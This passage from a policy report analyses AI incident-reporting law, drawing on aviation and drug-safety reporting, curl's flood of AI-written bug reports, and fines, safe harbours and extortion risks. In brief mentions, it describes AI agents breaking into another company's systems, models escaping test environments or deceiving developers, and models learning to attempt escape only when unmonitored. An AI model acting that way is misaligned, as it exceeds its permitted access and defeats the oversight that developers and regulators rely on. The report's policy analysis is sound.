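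### Machine-written vulnerability reports

Maintainers of free software have already faced such a flood. The best-documented case is curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid rewards to people who found security flaws in it. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), its founder, Daniel Stenberg, reported that about 20% of submissions in 2025, as of July, were what he called AI slop, plausible text generated by language models about flaws that did not exist. Only about 5% of that year's submissions described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years.

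The curl project has a security team of seven. Each report occupied three or four members for half an hour to three hours each, so a report of an invented flaw could take up to 12 hours of skilled work, though its sender might have produced it in a minute. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of that month.

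Most of these senders wanted money, and many probably believed what the model had told them, so the case is not evidence of sabotage. California pays nothing for incident reports, which removes the main motive. But the case shows that a few careless people can exhaust a small team of experts, and someone who meant harm could do it more thoroughly.

Curl later received better AI-assisted reports. In autumn 2025 a researcher used AI tools to compile a long list of possible defects in its code, which led the maintainers to make about 50 fixes. By spring 2026 Stenberg said that slop had given way to a large volume of reports, many of them good. An authority that rejected all machine-written reports would have missed these. The better reports also made more work, because maintainers have to fix a real flaw as well as reply to the report. If AI agents learn to detect other agents' misconduct reliably,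 an incident office could receive too many accurate reports for its staff to investigate.

### What outside reports are worth

The simplest defence against bad reports is to ignore those from the public, which SB 53 permits. That would lose useful information, because outsiders sometimes know about an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. The victims of an AI agent, the customers of a company that uses it and independent researchers can all have evidence that the developer lacks or would prefer not to disclose.

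Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this gap is growing. A developer that releases a model's weights publicly can no longer observe what the model does, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover every company involved in putting a model to use. They also think New York's RAISE Act gives some companies reason to avoid reporting. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal protection for outside evaluators on similar grounds, because evaluators can reveal more than developers choose to disclose.

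Outside reports also make concealment riskier. In the earlier example, under California's maximum fine, the chance of exposure had to rise from 20% to about 66% before reporting an incident became cheaper than hiding it. To raise it that far by itself, a public channel would have to expose almost 60% of the incidents that would otherwise stay hidden. That is a lot to expect from an office that isn't required to read the reports it receives, but whistleblowers and journalists also raise the chance of exposure.

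A few genuine reports can therefore justify reading many poor ones, unless there are so many poor ones that officials miss the genuine ones. Matias and Zhang suggest making it easier to report and setting strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. Those standards would help officials recognize a competitor's complaint without having to reject it, which matters because a rival may be the first to notice a real failure. SB 53 doesn't require its reporting form to ask who is reporting or what they stand to gain, but the form must ask whether the incident was associated with internal use, which a member of the public will rarely know.

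## What aviation and medicine show about protecting those who report

Aviation authorities receive many reports of mistakes that nobody else noticed, partly because they promise not to punish the people who report them. But such a promise may not be enough. Doctors rarely risk punishment for reporting a drug's side effects, yet most side effects go unreported. The three American state AI laws require companies to report but offer no protection to those that comply.

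### How the American system works

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976, to this failure.

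The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots had good reason not to admit mistakes to it. The FAA therefore pays for a voluntary reporting system in which NASA, the space agency, receives the reports. Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, may report a hazard or a near miss.

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read every report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy. It de-identifies the report by removing any details that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original, so only the reporter has proof of who filed it.

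The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two legal protections. The first is use immunity, which bars the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. The FAA can still act on facts it learns from other sources, such as radar records. In those cases, the second protection allows the FAA to find that a pilot broke a rule but spares the pilot a fine or suspension if they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have. A pilot therefore gains nothing by avoiding the discovery of a mistake.

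The waiver does not cover:

- deliberate violations
- criminal offences
- accidents, which in American aviation law means events involving death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft
- cases that reveal a lack of qualification or competence
- anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

Use immunity has narrower exceptions, for crimes and accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names still attached. The system protects people who report close calls but withdraws most of its protection once serious harm has occurred. In California's AI law, by contrast, three of the four categories of critical safety incident require harm. If that law adopted the aviation exceptions, the protection would not cover most of the incidents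 that developers have to report.

The waiver works partly because pilots lose little by filing. Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000 in pay and there is a 2% chance that the FAA will learn of the violation from another source. Filing is then worth $400 to the pilot and takes perhaps half an hour. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to hide an incident, reporting cost $40 million. Pilots lose so little because the FAA never learns from the report who made the mistake.

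The waiver gives a pilot no reason to report a mistake that nobody else could have noticed, so any such report has to come from concern for safety. Pilots have a strong personal reason for that concern, because they are on board the aircraft.

NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, compared with about 400 in the early days, and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. That month it issued 36 safety alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, roughly one for every 250 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" on a closed stretch of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge.

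These numbers are good evidence that aviation staff trust the system. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. But the counts do not show what share of incidents people report, and they vary with the amount of flying. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. NASA also acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents that the reports prevented.

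### Denmark's reform

Denmark is a useful test case because it first weakened the confidentiality of aviation incident reports and then greatly strengthened it. Christensen (2007), then a director at the Danish aviation regulator, describes both changes in *Learning from Incidents*. In 1997 the regulator had to reveal the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. Airlines complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. In 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996.

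Air traffic controllers were also keeping quiet about mistakes. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained why on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked to hear more. Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001.

SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety encyclopaedia, describes the new rules. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report specified events, and the state can fine them if they don't. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline for the event, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports can no longer be obtained through freedom of information requests, and an official who reveals a reporter's identity commits an offence. An employer may still retrain a controller or restrict their duties for safety reasons,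 but not as a punishment.

The law also gives two people involved in the same event a reason to report it separately. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps their immunity only by reporting it too. Staying silent is risky for the controller because the pilot has a strong reason to report.

| Danish reports | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control, all events | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year |
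| Air traffic control, aircraft too close together | 15 in the previous year | 40 to 50 in the first year |
| Flight operations | Not given | More than 75% higher |
| All categories | Not given | 3,617 in 2002 |

The air traffic figures come from a guide by GAIN, the Global Aviation Information Network, and the other figures come from Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The increase in reports lasted. Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

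After the Danish reform, reports of aircraft coming too close together roughly tripled. That is a large improvement, but the often-cited rise from 15 to 980 total reports overstates how much more candid controllers became. All 15 of the earlier reports were of this type. After the reform, controllers also had to report events such as equipment failures and departures from procedure, which account for more than 900 of the new reports.

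The choice of starting year also affects the result, because part of the apparent success may have been a recovery from the damage of 1997. If reports on flight operations fell by half after 1996, as the total did, and stayed at that level until the reform, a rise of 75% would bring them back to only about 88% of their 1996 level. The actual rise was somewhat more than 75%, and flight reports may not have followed the total.

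A before-and-after comparison also cannot show which part of the reform increased reporting, because Denmark introduced a duty to report, fines for not reporting, immunity and confidentiality at about the same time. Naviair, the air traffic control company, also briefed its controllers extensively, set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, and let staff report electronically. Any of these changes could have increased the number of reports. The earlier fall in reports is better evidence about confidentiality, because the main known change in 1997 was that outsiders could read the reports. But Christensen gives no comparison with a country that kept its reports secret throughout. Neither the fall nor the later rise in reports shows whether flying became safer.

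### Europe joins a duty to protection

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) applies a similar approach throughout the bloc. Pilots, engineers, controllers, ground handlers and certain others must report significant safety events to their organisation within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. The organisation then has 72 hours to inform the authority, so a report can take up to six days to reach the authority. The duty covers events that could endanger someone if uncorrected, so it includes near misses. Each organisation must also accept voluntary reports about anything else that staff consider dangerous.

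The protection is based on "just culture", the idea that employers and authorities should not punish people for decisions that fit their training and experience, but need not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. Officials may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach they learn of solely through a report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise. An employee named in someone else's report is also protected, unless they intentionally failed to report an event they had a duty to report.

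The regulation does not stop injured people from suing. Member states can choose whether to extend its ban on using reports as evidence to civil and criminal cases.

In its evaluation of the regulation, the European Commission (2021) found that the number of reports reaching the central European database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. The increase was larger than forecast from earlier trends and air traffic, and the reports were about 10% more complete. This is stronger evidence than Denmark's comparison because it accounts for growth in flying, but it cannot separate the effect of the duty to report from the effect of the protection for those who report.

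The effect on safety is less certain. The European Commission's public summary credits the regulation with contributing to safer aviation, but the evaluation it summarizes says only that more reporting may have contributed.

The protection was also weaker in practice than on paper. Eleven member states had failed to name a body to enforce it. Only four of 31 participants in an industry workshop knew of such a body in their country. Just seven states had any arrangement between aviation authorities and the courts about the use of reports. Of 25 industry representatives, 23 said it was unclear what happened to a report after they sent it to the authority, which gives staff little reason to send another.

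Pilots' survey answers are consistent with partial success in protecting those who report. In an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, 84% trusted their airline's just culture, but a third admitted that they had not reported safety information or had reported too little. In an earlier survey of pilots based in Australia, 57% trusted their airline's just culture and 53% admitted the same. European law explicitly protects those who report, but the surveys cannot show that the law caused the difference.

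### When protection lapses

According to *Procedural Justice for All*, researchers have long argued that fear of the courts keeps aviation staff from reporting. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, write that reporting falls dramatically or even stops when people who report confidentially risk being exposed, for example through judicial proceedings. They add that confidential reports tend to be more candid than others, so a count of reports may understate how much information is lost. The clearest documented example is Denmark's experience after 1997.

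Many US airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews reports and normally deals with honest mistakes without punishment. In October 2008 the pilots' programme at American Airlines lapsed because the airline and the union could not agree on its terms, including protection from company discipline. Programmes at Delta and Comair also lapsed in those years. Pilots could still report to NASA, but their airlines lost a direct source of information.

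These lapses show how easily a labour dispute can end a voluntary programme. They are poor evidence of how pilots respond to weaker protection, because the reporting channel itself closed.

A fall in reports can also be hard to interpret when a programme stays open. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs reporting programmes for smaller operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation attributes the decline to safer flying, better compliance with the rules, preventive training, and seasonal effects such as winter weather and holiday traffic, but adds that fewer people may also have been taking part.

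### Why most drug reactions go unreported

In most countries, doctors report suspected drug reactions voluntarily and usually have little to fear from doing so. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of reactions were never reported to the authorities. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

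That range makes it very difficult to estimate the true number of reactions. 100 reports represent about 560 reactions if doctors fail to report 82% of them, but 5,000 if they fail to report 98%.

Newer estimates vary even more. Alatawi and Hansen (2017) compared the number of reactions reported to the FDA with the number expected from published research and drug use. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the FDA had received between 0.01% and 44% of the expected reports, depending on the reaction. For some other drugs it had received more than 100%, which suggests errors in the estimates or a surge in reporting, which publicity and lawsuits can cause.

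Legally requiring doctors to report does not solve the problem either. American health professionals must report anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after many routine vaccinations. Miller and colleagues (2020) estimated that the national reporting system captured between 13% and 76% of anaphylaxis cases, depending on the vaccine. Those rates are much higher than 6%, perhaps because anaphylaxis is dramatic and usually starts soon after the injection.

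Hospitals have trouble even with internal reporting. The US health department's inspector general found in 2025 that hospitals had not recorded about half of the harm their Medicare patients suffered, often because staff did not regard the events as harm.

Christensen's four conditions for reporting help explain these gaps: someone must recognise an event, want to report it, know about the system and find it easy enough to use. A weakness in any one condition limits the whole system. If each had an independent 50% chance of being met, people would report only about 6% of events, which happens to match the median in Hazell and Shakir's review. If legal protection then made everyone willing to report, the rate would only double, to 12.5%.

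Bird strikes are the opposite case. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that people report 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft to the FAA. A dead bird in an engine is easy to recognise, and usually nobody is to blame. More than ten reporting systems also contribute to the count, so one person's failure to report matters less.

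Some AI incidents have a clear cause, like a bird strike, while others have an uncertain one, like a suspected drug reaction. When an agent breaks into another company's computers, investigators can use the logs to establish what happened. But when a person harms themselves after months of conversations with a chatbot, it may be unclear whether the chatbot contributed. Protection from punishment will do little to get such harm reported if nobody connects it to the model.

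### What a duty on manufacturers adds

Drug manufacturers, unlike most doctors, have a legal duty to report. In the United States they must tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning of it. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined about 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to 2014 and found that manufacturers had sent roughly 10% of them late. Reports involving a patient's death were more likely to be late.

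Manufacturers sent about 90% of these reports on time, but doctors and patients may have told nobody about most of the reactions that occurred. A company can meet its deadline for every case it hears about and still know of only a small share of the harm. The study also could not include cases that manufacturers received but never reported.

AI developers are in a better position than drug companies when a model runs on their own servers, because they can examine its logs. Their position is similar when the harm happens later, in someone's life or in another company's systems, and worse when they have released the weights for others to run.

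CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, concludes that no single reporting channel is enough. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. For AI, it proposes combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary ones from individuals and groups, and a channel for the public. The evidence from medicine supports this, although more channels would also bring in more poor reports, which can make good ones harder to find.

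### Protecting a person is easier than protecting a company

The aviation schemes described so far mainly protect individuals, while the AI laws require companies to report. A pilot fears losing a licence or a job, and the state and the employer can promise not to take them away. A company may fear lawsuits and lost customers far more than a fine. Europe's aviation regulation leaves injured people's lawsuits to national law, so copying it for AI would leave most of the $40 million reporting cost in the earlier example in place.

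Legislators could go further and block the lawsuits, but that would deny victims compensation, whereas passengers lose no compensation when the FAA spares a pilot a suspension.

The conditions for protection are also hard to apply to companies. The FAA's waiver covers only unintentional violations, and a slip by one pilot is fairly easy to identify. A developer's failure may combine an engineer's mistake, a manager's decision to continue testing and a director's refusal to pay for monitoring. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, but it continued testing after it detected irregular activity.

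The five-year rule would also be harsher on companies than on pilots. If a pilot has a 1% chance each year that the FAA will find a violation, the chance of a clean record over five years is about 95%. A large developer with a 50% chance each year would have a clean record only about 3% of the time.

Aviation does have a scheme for companies. An airline that discloses its own unintentional violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation and fixes the cause can usually avoid a fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used the scheme to disclose that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. The responsible FAA supervisor then let the airline keep flying them for several more days without inspecting them. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

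The Southwest case shows why a company's self-report needs more checking than a pilot's. A pilot can tell NASA everything useful in one report, but a company also has to make expensive changes, and an official who grants protection too readily may remove the pressure to make them.

Protection for individuals could still help inside an AI developer. An engineer who made a configuration error could report it internally without fear, as a European mechanic can, and the company would learn of more incidents. But that knowledge would also start its legal deadlines. Europe's aviation rules deal with this by requiring both the employee and the organisation to report. The reporting clauses of the American AI laws require only the developer to report, so a manager who discourages internal reports can keep the company from learning of incidents without making any employee break the reporting law.

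Who receives the report also matters. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine industries and found that few systems both produce lessons and hold companies accountable, because the two aims need different designs. A company will hesitate to volunteer information to an agency that can fine it. NASA has no power to punish pilots, so it can promise them that it won't. In Illinois, by contrast, a developer's report goes directly to the Attorney General, who can sue over violations of the same law.

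### Attackers and small numbers

Most air incidents don't involve an attacker. A pilot who reads how a colleague misread a chart can avoid the same mistake, and hardly anyone would want to repeat it on purpose. NASA can therefore publish detailed accounts in a public database after removing the names. A detailed account of a jailbreak would help an attacker even without the names.

Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between safety reporting, which aims to protect outsiders from an AI system, and security reporting, which aims to protect the system from attackers. Security reports need more information about the attacker, and the system's operator is normally the victim. Aviation's lessons apply best to AI failures without an outside attacker, such as an agent that exceeds its instructions. Even then, a full description of the failure may reveal a weakness that someone else could exploit.

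Removing names also protects reporters much better in a large group. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders when it introduced its system. If each were equally likely to have sent a report, a random guess at the sender would be right less than 0.02% of the time. With five frontier developers, it would be right 20% of the time, even without any details of the incident. A date or a mention of a particular kind of agent could be enough to reveal which developer sent the report.

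Aviation has had this problem on a smaller scale. The European Commission found that readers could sometimes work out who was involved in a report from the circumstances it described, especially in small organisations, even after officials had removed the names. Frontier AI developers are easier to identify than small airlines because there are far fewer of them. One employee among a developer's thousands might still remain anonymous, provided that more than a few people worked on the test in question.

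The small number of developers also limits what an authority can learn from patterns in reports. If AI reports led to alerts as rarely as NASA's did in February 2026, an authority that received 20 reports a year would issue one alert about every 12 years. It would have to learn much more from each report, by questioning the developer and examining its records. It could practically do this for 20 reports, but only if it knew which company sent each one.

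## Drafting choices that reduce the damage

Legislators could reduce many of these problems by borrowing from laws on cyberattacks, chemical spills and product security, though nearly every remedy makes some other problem worse. The most useful model is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), because it combines a duty to report with legal protection for the report. After the break-in at Hugging Face, two organisations also published proposals specifically for AI. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, published one by Arnold and Llerena in July 2026, and GovAI published seven recommendations in September.

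| Remedy | Problem it reduces | Problem it can worsen | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice first, full report later | Guesswork, leaks before a fix | False alarms | EU Cyber Resilience Act; optional under SB 53 |
| Clock that outsiders can check | Delayed "discovery" | Extortion over a provable deadline | CIRCIA, for ransom payments |
| Prompt notification, delayed publication | Publicity before a fix | Secrecy | SEC rule, in rare cases |
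| Ban on using reports as evidence | Silence from fear of lawsuits | Shelter for negligence | CIRCIA |
| Fines for hiding, not for the incident | Silence | Extortion | SB 53, in part |
| Lower fines for late reports | Extortion, continued hiding | Deliberate delay | Not guaranteed by any of the AI laws |
| Duty to monitor and keep records | Strategic ignorance | Privacy risks, legal exposure | EU AI Act, in part |
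| Limits on detail, secure storage | Leaks | Reports too thin to learn from | CIRCIA; SB 53, in part |
| Checks on outside reports | False reports, flooding | Fewer tips from insiders | Not in SB 53 |
| One report for several authorities | Duplicate work, extra copies | Loss of legal protection | CIRCIA and SB 53, under conditions |

### Which events to report

Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill for a national reporting duty, most reports would no longer depend on harm having occurred. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, lists four triggers for a report. Three require no injury or damage: unauthorised access to model weights, a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, and loss of control. A developer would have 72 hours to report any of them.

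The commentary takes "loss of control" to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment, and recommends that the bill say so. It also notes that a developer that wants fewer reportable escapes could train its model against the attempts it detects, which might teach the model to try only when it isn't being monitored. Reports would fall whether the model had become safer or just better at hiding its attempts. Nobody has shown that a reporting law has had this effect, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a fall in reports as proof of progress.

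Any fixed list of events will also become outdated. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to revise the list, so that it could add surprising new events and drop ones that everybody understands. The California Legislature took a narrower approach, requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. That requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. A flexible list makes companies less sure of their obligations and gives lobbyists a second chance to narrow them.

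### A notice first and the details later

In the first days of an incident, a developer's engineers are trying to stop it and may not know the cause. If the law requires a full account at that point, the developer has to guess or take engineers off the repair. Requiring only a brief notice at this stage avoids that problem, and anyone who steals the notice will find little in it to exploit before the weakness is fixed.

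California already uses two-stage reporting for chemical accidents. Federal law requires companies to notify the authorities immediately after certain hazardous releases and send a written follow-up. Under the California Health and Safety Code's *Followup emergency notice; form*, the follow-up goes on a form approved by the Office of Emergency Services, which also receives AI incident reports. The Office therefore knows how to run a two-stage system, although SB 53 makes the second stage optional for AI incidents.

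CIRCIA's draft rule also has two stages. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes public meetings that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held in June. Companies objected that they would know too little after 72 hours, and CISA answered that they could send supplemental reports later.

The second deadline, for the full report, should be a set number of days. If the report is due only once the incident is "resolved", the company can postpone it by keeping the incident open. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has this weakness, because its final report on a vulnerability is due only after a fix becomes available. A 30-day deadline, with extensions on request, would avoid this.

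Short notices take little effort to send, so an authority will get more false alarms. Several speakers at CISA's meetings feared that its broad definition of an incident would overwhelm the agency with low-value reports. The risk is smaller for an office that receives reports from only a handful of frontier developers.

### A clock that outsiders can check

The deadlines in the state AI laws depend on what a developer discovered or believed, and often only its own records can show when that was. CIRCIA has a better starting point for ransom payments, which a company must disclose within 24 hours of making them, because investigators can often date a payment from financial records. For an AI incident, the closest equivalents to a payment date are the time of an alert in a tamper-proof log and the time an outsider sends the developer evidence.

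Starting the reporting clock at the first alert would force developers to report alarms before checking them. If an outsider's message started it instead, anyone could do so by email, and a gang would have dated proof of any missed deadline. As a compromise, the message could start a duty to investigate. The developer would have, say, seven days to examine the evidence and record a conclusion, and the reporting clock would start on the seventh day if it had done neither. A developer that investigated a false claim and dismissed it for good reasons would have a record to show the regulator.

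This helps only if victims know whom to warn. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to identify the developer behind an agent, which would also make the reporting deadline more effective.

### Delaying publication but not notification

Officials need to know about an unfixed weakness immediately, but public disclosure can sometimes wait. CIRCIA keeps reports out of public records but requires CISA to check immediately whether each one is connected to an ongoing threat and, where possible, to send out anonymised warnings and defensive measures. CISA must also write principles on when and how to share vulnerabilities. California's SB 53 also keeps reports confidential but does not require anyone to send a warning.

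Critics of confidentiality object that other developers and the public may never learn what went wrong. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the copies that reach California's legislators may be redacted to protect trade secrets. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. GovAI wants developers to write plans for fixing failures, officials to check that developers carry them out, and other companies to learn from the failures.

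The largest developers can already warn one another under a Frontier Model Forum agreement, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use it. Developers outside the agreement have no assurance of being warned.

Arnold and Llerena make a good case for publicity. After the Hugging Face break-in, academics, critics and employees of rival companies, most of them outside government, publicly asked many of the most useful questions. Arnold and Llerena accept that some details are dangerous to publish. A law could address both concerns by letting officials withhold an account of an incident until the developer has fixed the weakness, and by setting a deadline for publishing the lessons without the attack method. The deadline also matters for extortion, because a gang can demand payment for silence only while the incident is still secret.

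### What CIRCIA protects

CIRCIA will require many companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they happened. The duty is not yet in force. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final one. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. The text was not public when the review began, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), so the rule's exact scope was unknown. Under the draft, a large AI developer could fall within the information technology sector, and a theft of model weights could count as a "substantial loss of confidentiality".

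The protections are in the statute itself, the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*:

- **Evidence.** No court or regulator may receive the report as evidence, and opponents cannot demand it in discovery. The same applies to drafts and other documents that exist solely to prepare it.
- **Regulation.** Federal, state and local authorities may not regulate or punish the company using information they obtained solely through the report.
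- **Lawsuits.** Nobody can sue the company merely for submitting a report that complies with the rule.
- **Privilege.** The company does not lose legal privilege or trade secret protection by reporting.
- **Publicity.** The report is exempt from federal and state public records laws, and CISA must remove the victim's identity before sharing the information with infrastructure companies or the public.

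Voluntary reports get the same protections, under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code.

These provisions would close two gaps in SB 53. An injured person's lawyer could no longer obtain the developer's copy of the report, and the developer could include its lawyers' analysis without giving up privilege.

CIRCIA's protections for a report do not shield the company from the consequences of the incident. Customers can still sue over a breach and demand server logs, emails and any other record that the company did not create solely for the report. A regulator can act on the same facts if it learns them from another source. The government may also use a report to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from the incident. The usual target would be the attacker, but CIRCIA's wording does not exempt the company's staff.

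In the earlier cost model, confidentiality cut the cost of reporting from $40 million to $10 million, so a company that trusted its report to stay confidential would file it even without a fine. Such protection would give companies more reason for that trust, but a state can provide only part of it. California can bind its own courts and agencies. Federal courts, however, apply federal privilege law to federal claims, so shareholders suing under federal securities law might still obtain the report.

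### Whether a safe harbour shelters negligence

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), an earlier proposal from the think tank IAPS, suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting.

A developer could ignore warnings for months, file a report and use the safe harbour to escape the consequences. The risk depends on what the safe harbour covers. Use immunity only stops the report from being used against the developer, so a plaintiff can still prove negligence from other evidence. In OpenAI's case, a court could still see the logs of irregular activity in May. A safe harbour that also blocked lawsuits over the incident would excuse the decision to continue testing and leave any victims without compensation.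 As a middle option, a legislature could reduce only the state's own penalty, and only for a developer that reports truthfully and repairs the fault.

Use immunity also has a drawback, because a company could put every embarrassing fact into its report and later argue that regulators learned of them only there. CIRCIA's word "solely" limits this tactic, but it leaves unclear whether officials can use a log they would not have requested without the report. The FAA's rule for pilots gives broader protection and also excludes evidence derived from the report. CIRCIA's narrower protection is the safer rule to apply to AI developers, because their logs may be the only other proof of what happened.

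A pilot scheme would let officials change the terms before making them permanent. But because there are so few frontier developers, it might produce too few reports to show whether the safe harbour had made companies more candid.

### The conflict over fines

Companies have more reason to report an incident if the law fines them for hiding it rather than for the incident itself. SB 53 comes close to punishing only concealment, but it also penalizes large developers that break their own safety frameworks. Use immunity would prevent the state from using a company's incident report to prove that it broke its framework.

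The size of the fine is difficult to set because a larger fine makes hiding an incident more expensive but also lets gangs demand more for their silence. In the earlier examples, a hidden incident comes out 20% of the time, and paying a gang has a 40% chance of keeping it secret. Every extra dollar of fine therefore adds 20 cents to the average cost of hiding, but 40 cents to what a gang can charge a company that hides anyway.

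| Situation | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice | Most a gang can charge for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1m | $40m | $12.2m | Hide | $16.4m |
| Fine of $140m | $40m | $40m | Equal | $72m |
| Fine of $300m | $40m | $72m | Report | $136m |
| Fine of $1m, 70% chance of exposure | $40m | $42.7m | Report | $6.2m |
| Fine of $1m, protected report | $10m | $12.2m | Report | $16.4m |

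The last column uses the earlier figure of $40 million for the cost of exposure. If exposure of a cover-up cost $60 million, as in the hiding column, most of the prices would be $8 million higher.

A company that weighs the costs will report an incident to avoid a $300 million fine, which leaves a gang no missed deadline to exploit. The companies at risk are the ones that hide an incident anyway, perhaps because a security chief kept it from the board or a lawyer misread the law.

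Making hidden incidents more likely to come out (the fourth row) avoids the conflict, because it gives companies more reason to report and makes a gang's promise of silence worth less. Whistleblower protection, independent investigators and reliable identification of agents all raise the chance of exposure. Legal protection for reports (the last row) makes reporting less risky for companies without raising what a gang can charge for silence. A legislature that adopted these measures could keep its fines fairly low.

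### Amnesty for late reports

A large fine meant to make companies report on time also gives a company that has already missed its deadline a strong reason never to report. If a late report brings the full $300 million fine, coming forward costs the company $340 million, while staying silent costs $72 million on average.

An amnesty would replace the full fine with a smaller late fee for companies that come forward voluntarily. If the fee were no more than $32 million, reporting late would be cheaper than continuing to hide. The amnesty would also weaken extortion. A company that pays a gang still has a 60% chance of facing the full fine, which works out to an average cost of $180 million. It would do better to file a confidential late report and pay the fee, and the gang could then no longer threaten it with the missed deadline.

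The amnesty has to stay open after a gang makes its threat, because otherwise it would exclude the companies that need it most. A gang might try to close it by complaining to the regulator first, but that would give away the secret it wanted the company to pay it to keep.

An amnesty with no late fee would encourage companies to delay reporting. Suppose a company would gain $20 million by waiting two months, perhaps because it is competing for a contract, and there is a 5% chance that the incident comes out in the meantime. Exposure would cost $360 million instead of $40 million, so the risk costs $16 million on average and the company expects to gain $4 million by waiting. In this example, a late fee between about $4 million and $32 million would discourage delay while still leaving the company a reason to report late. Officials will not know the right range for a real company, but a fee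 that rises daily at least gives the company a reason to report sooner.

An amnesty from the fine alone would do little in California, where the maximum fine is too small to keep a company silent, but it would matter more in the EU. A law offering amnesty would also have to specify whether late reports keep their other protections. CIRCIA's ban on regulatory use covers reports made "in accordance with" the Act, and its bar on lawsuits covers reports made "in conformance with" the rule, so a company that reports late may lose both.

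### Records and investigators

GovAI recommends a duty to preserve data, but this works only if missing logs don't help a developer in court. A legislature could let courts presume that the missing logs would have counted against the developer. CIRCIA's protections would not cover complete logs. That is a real burden on developers, but the logs also prevent use immunity from shielding negligence.

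Investigators also need the power to read the relevant records. GovAI proposes independent investigations, and Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would not provide the power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. The commentary cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents. The board published a useful inquiry into a break-in at Microsoft, but it had no subpoena power and no basis in statute. The government dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of American telecommunications companies.

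### Limits on detail and secure storage

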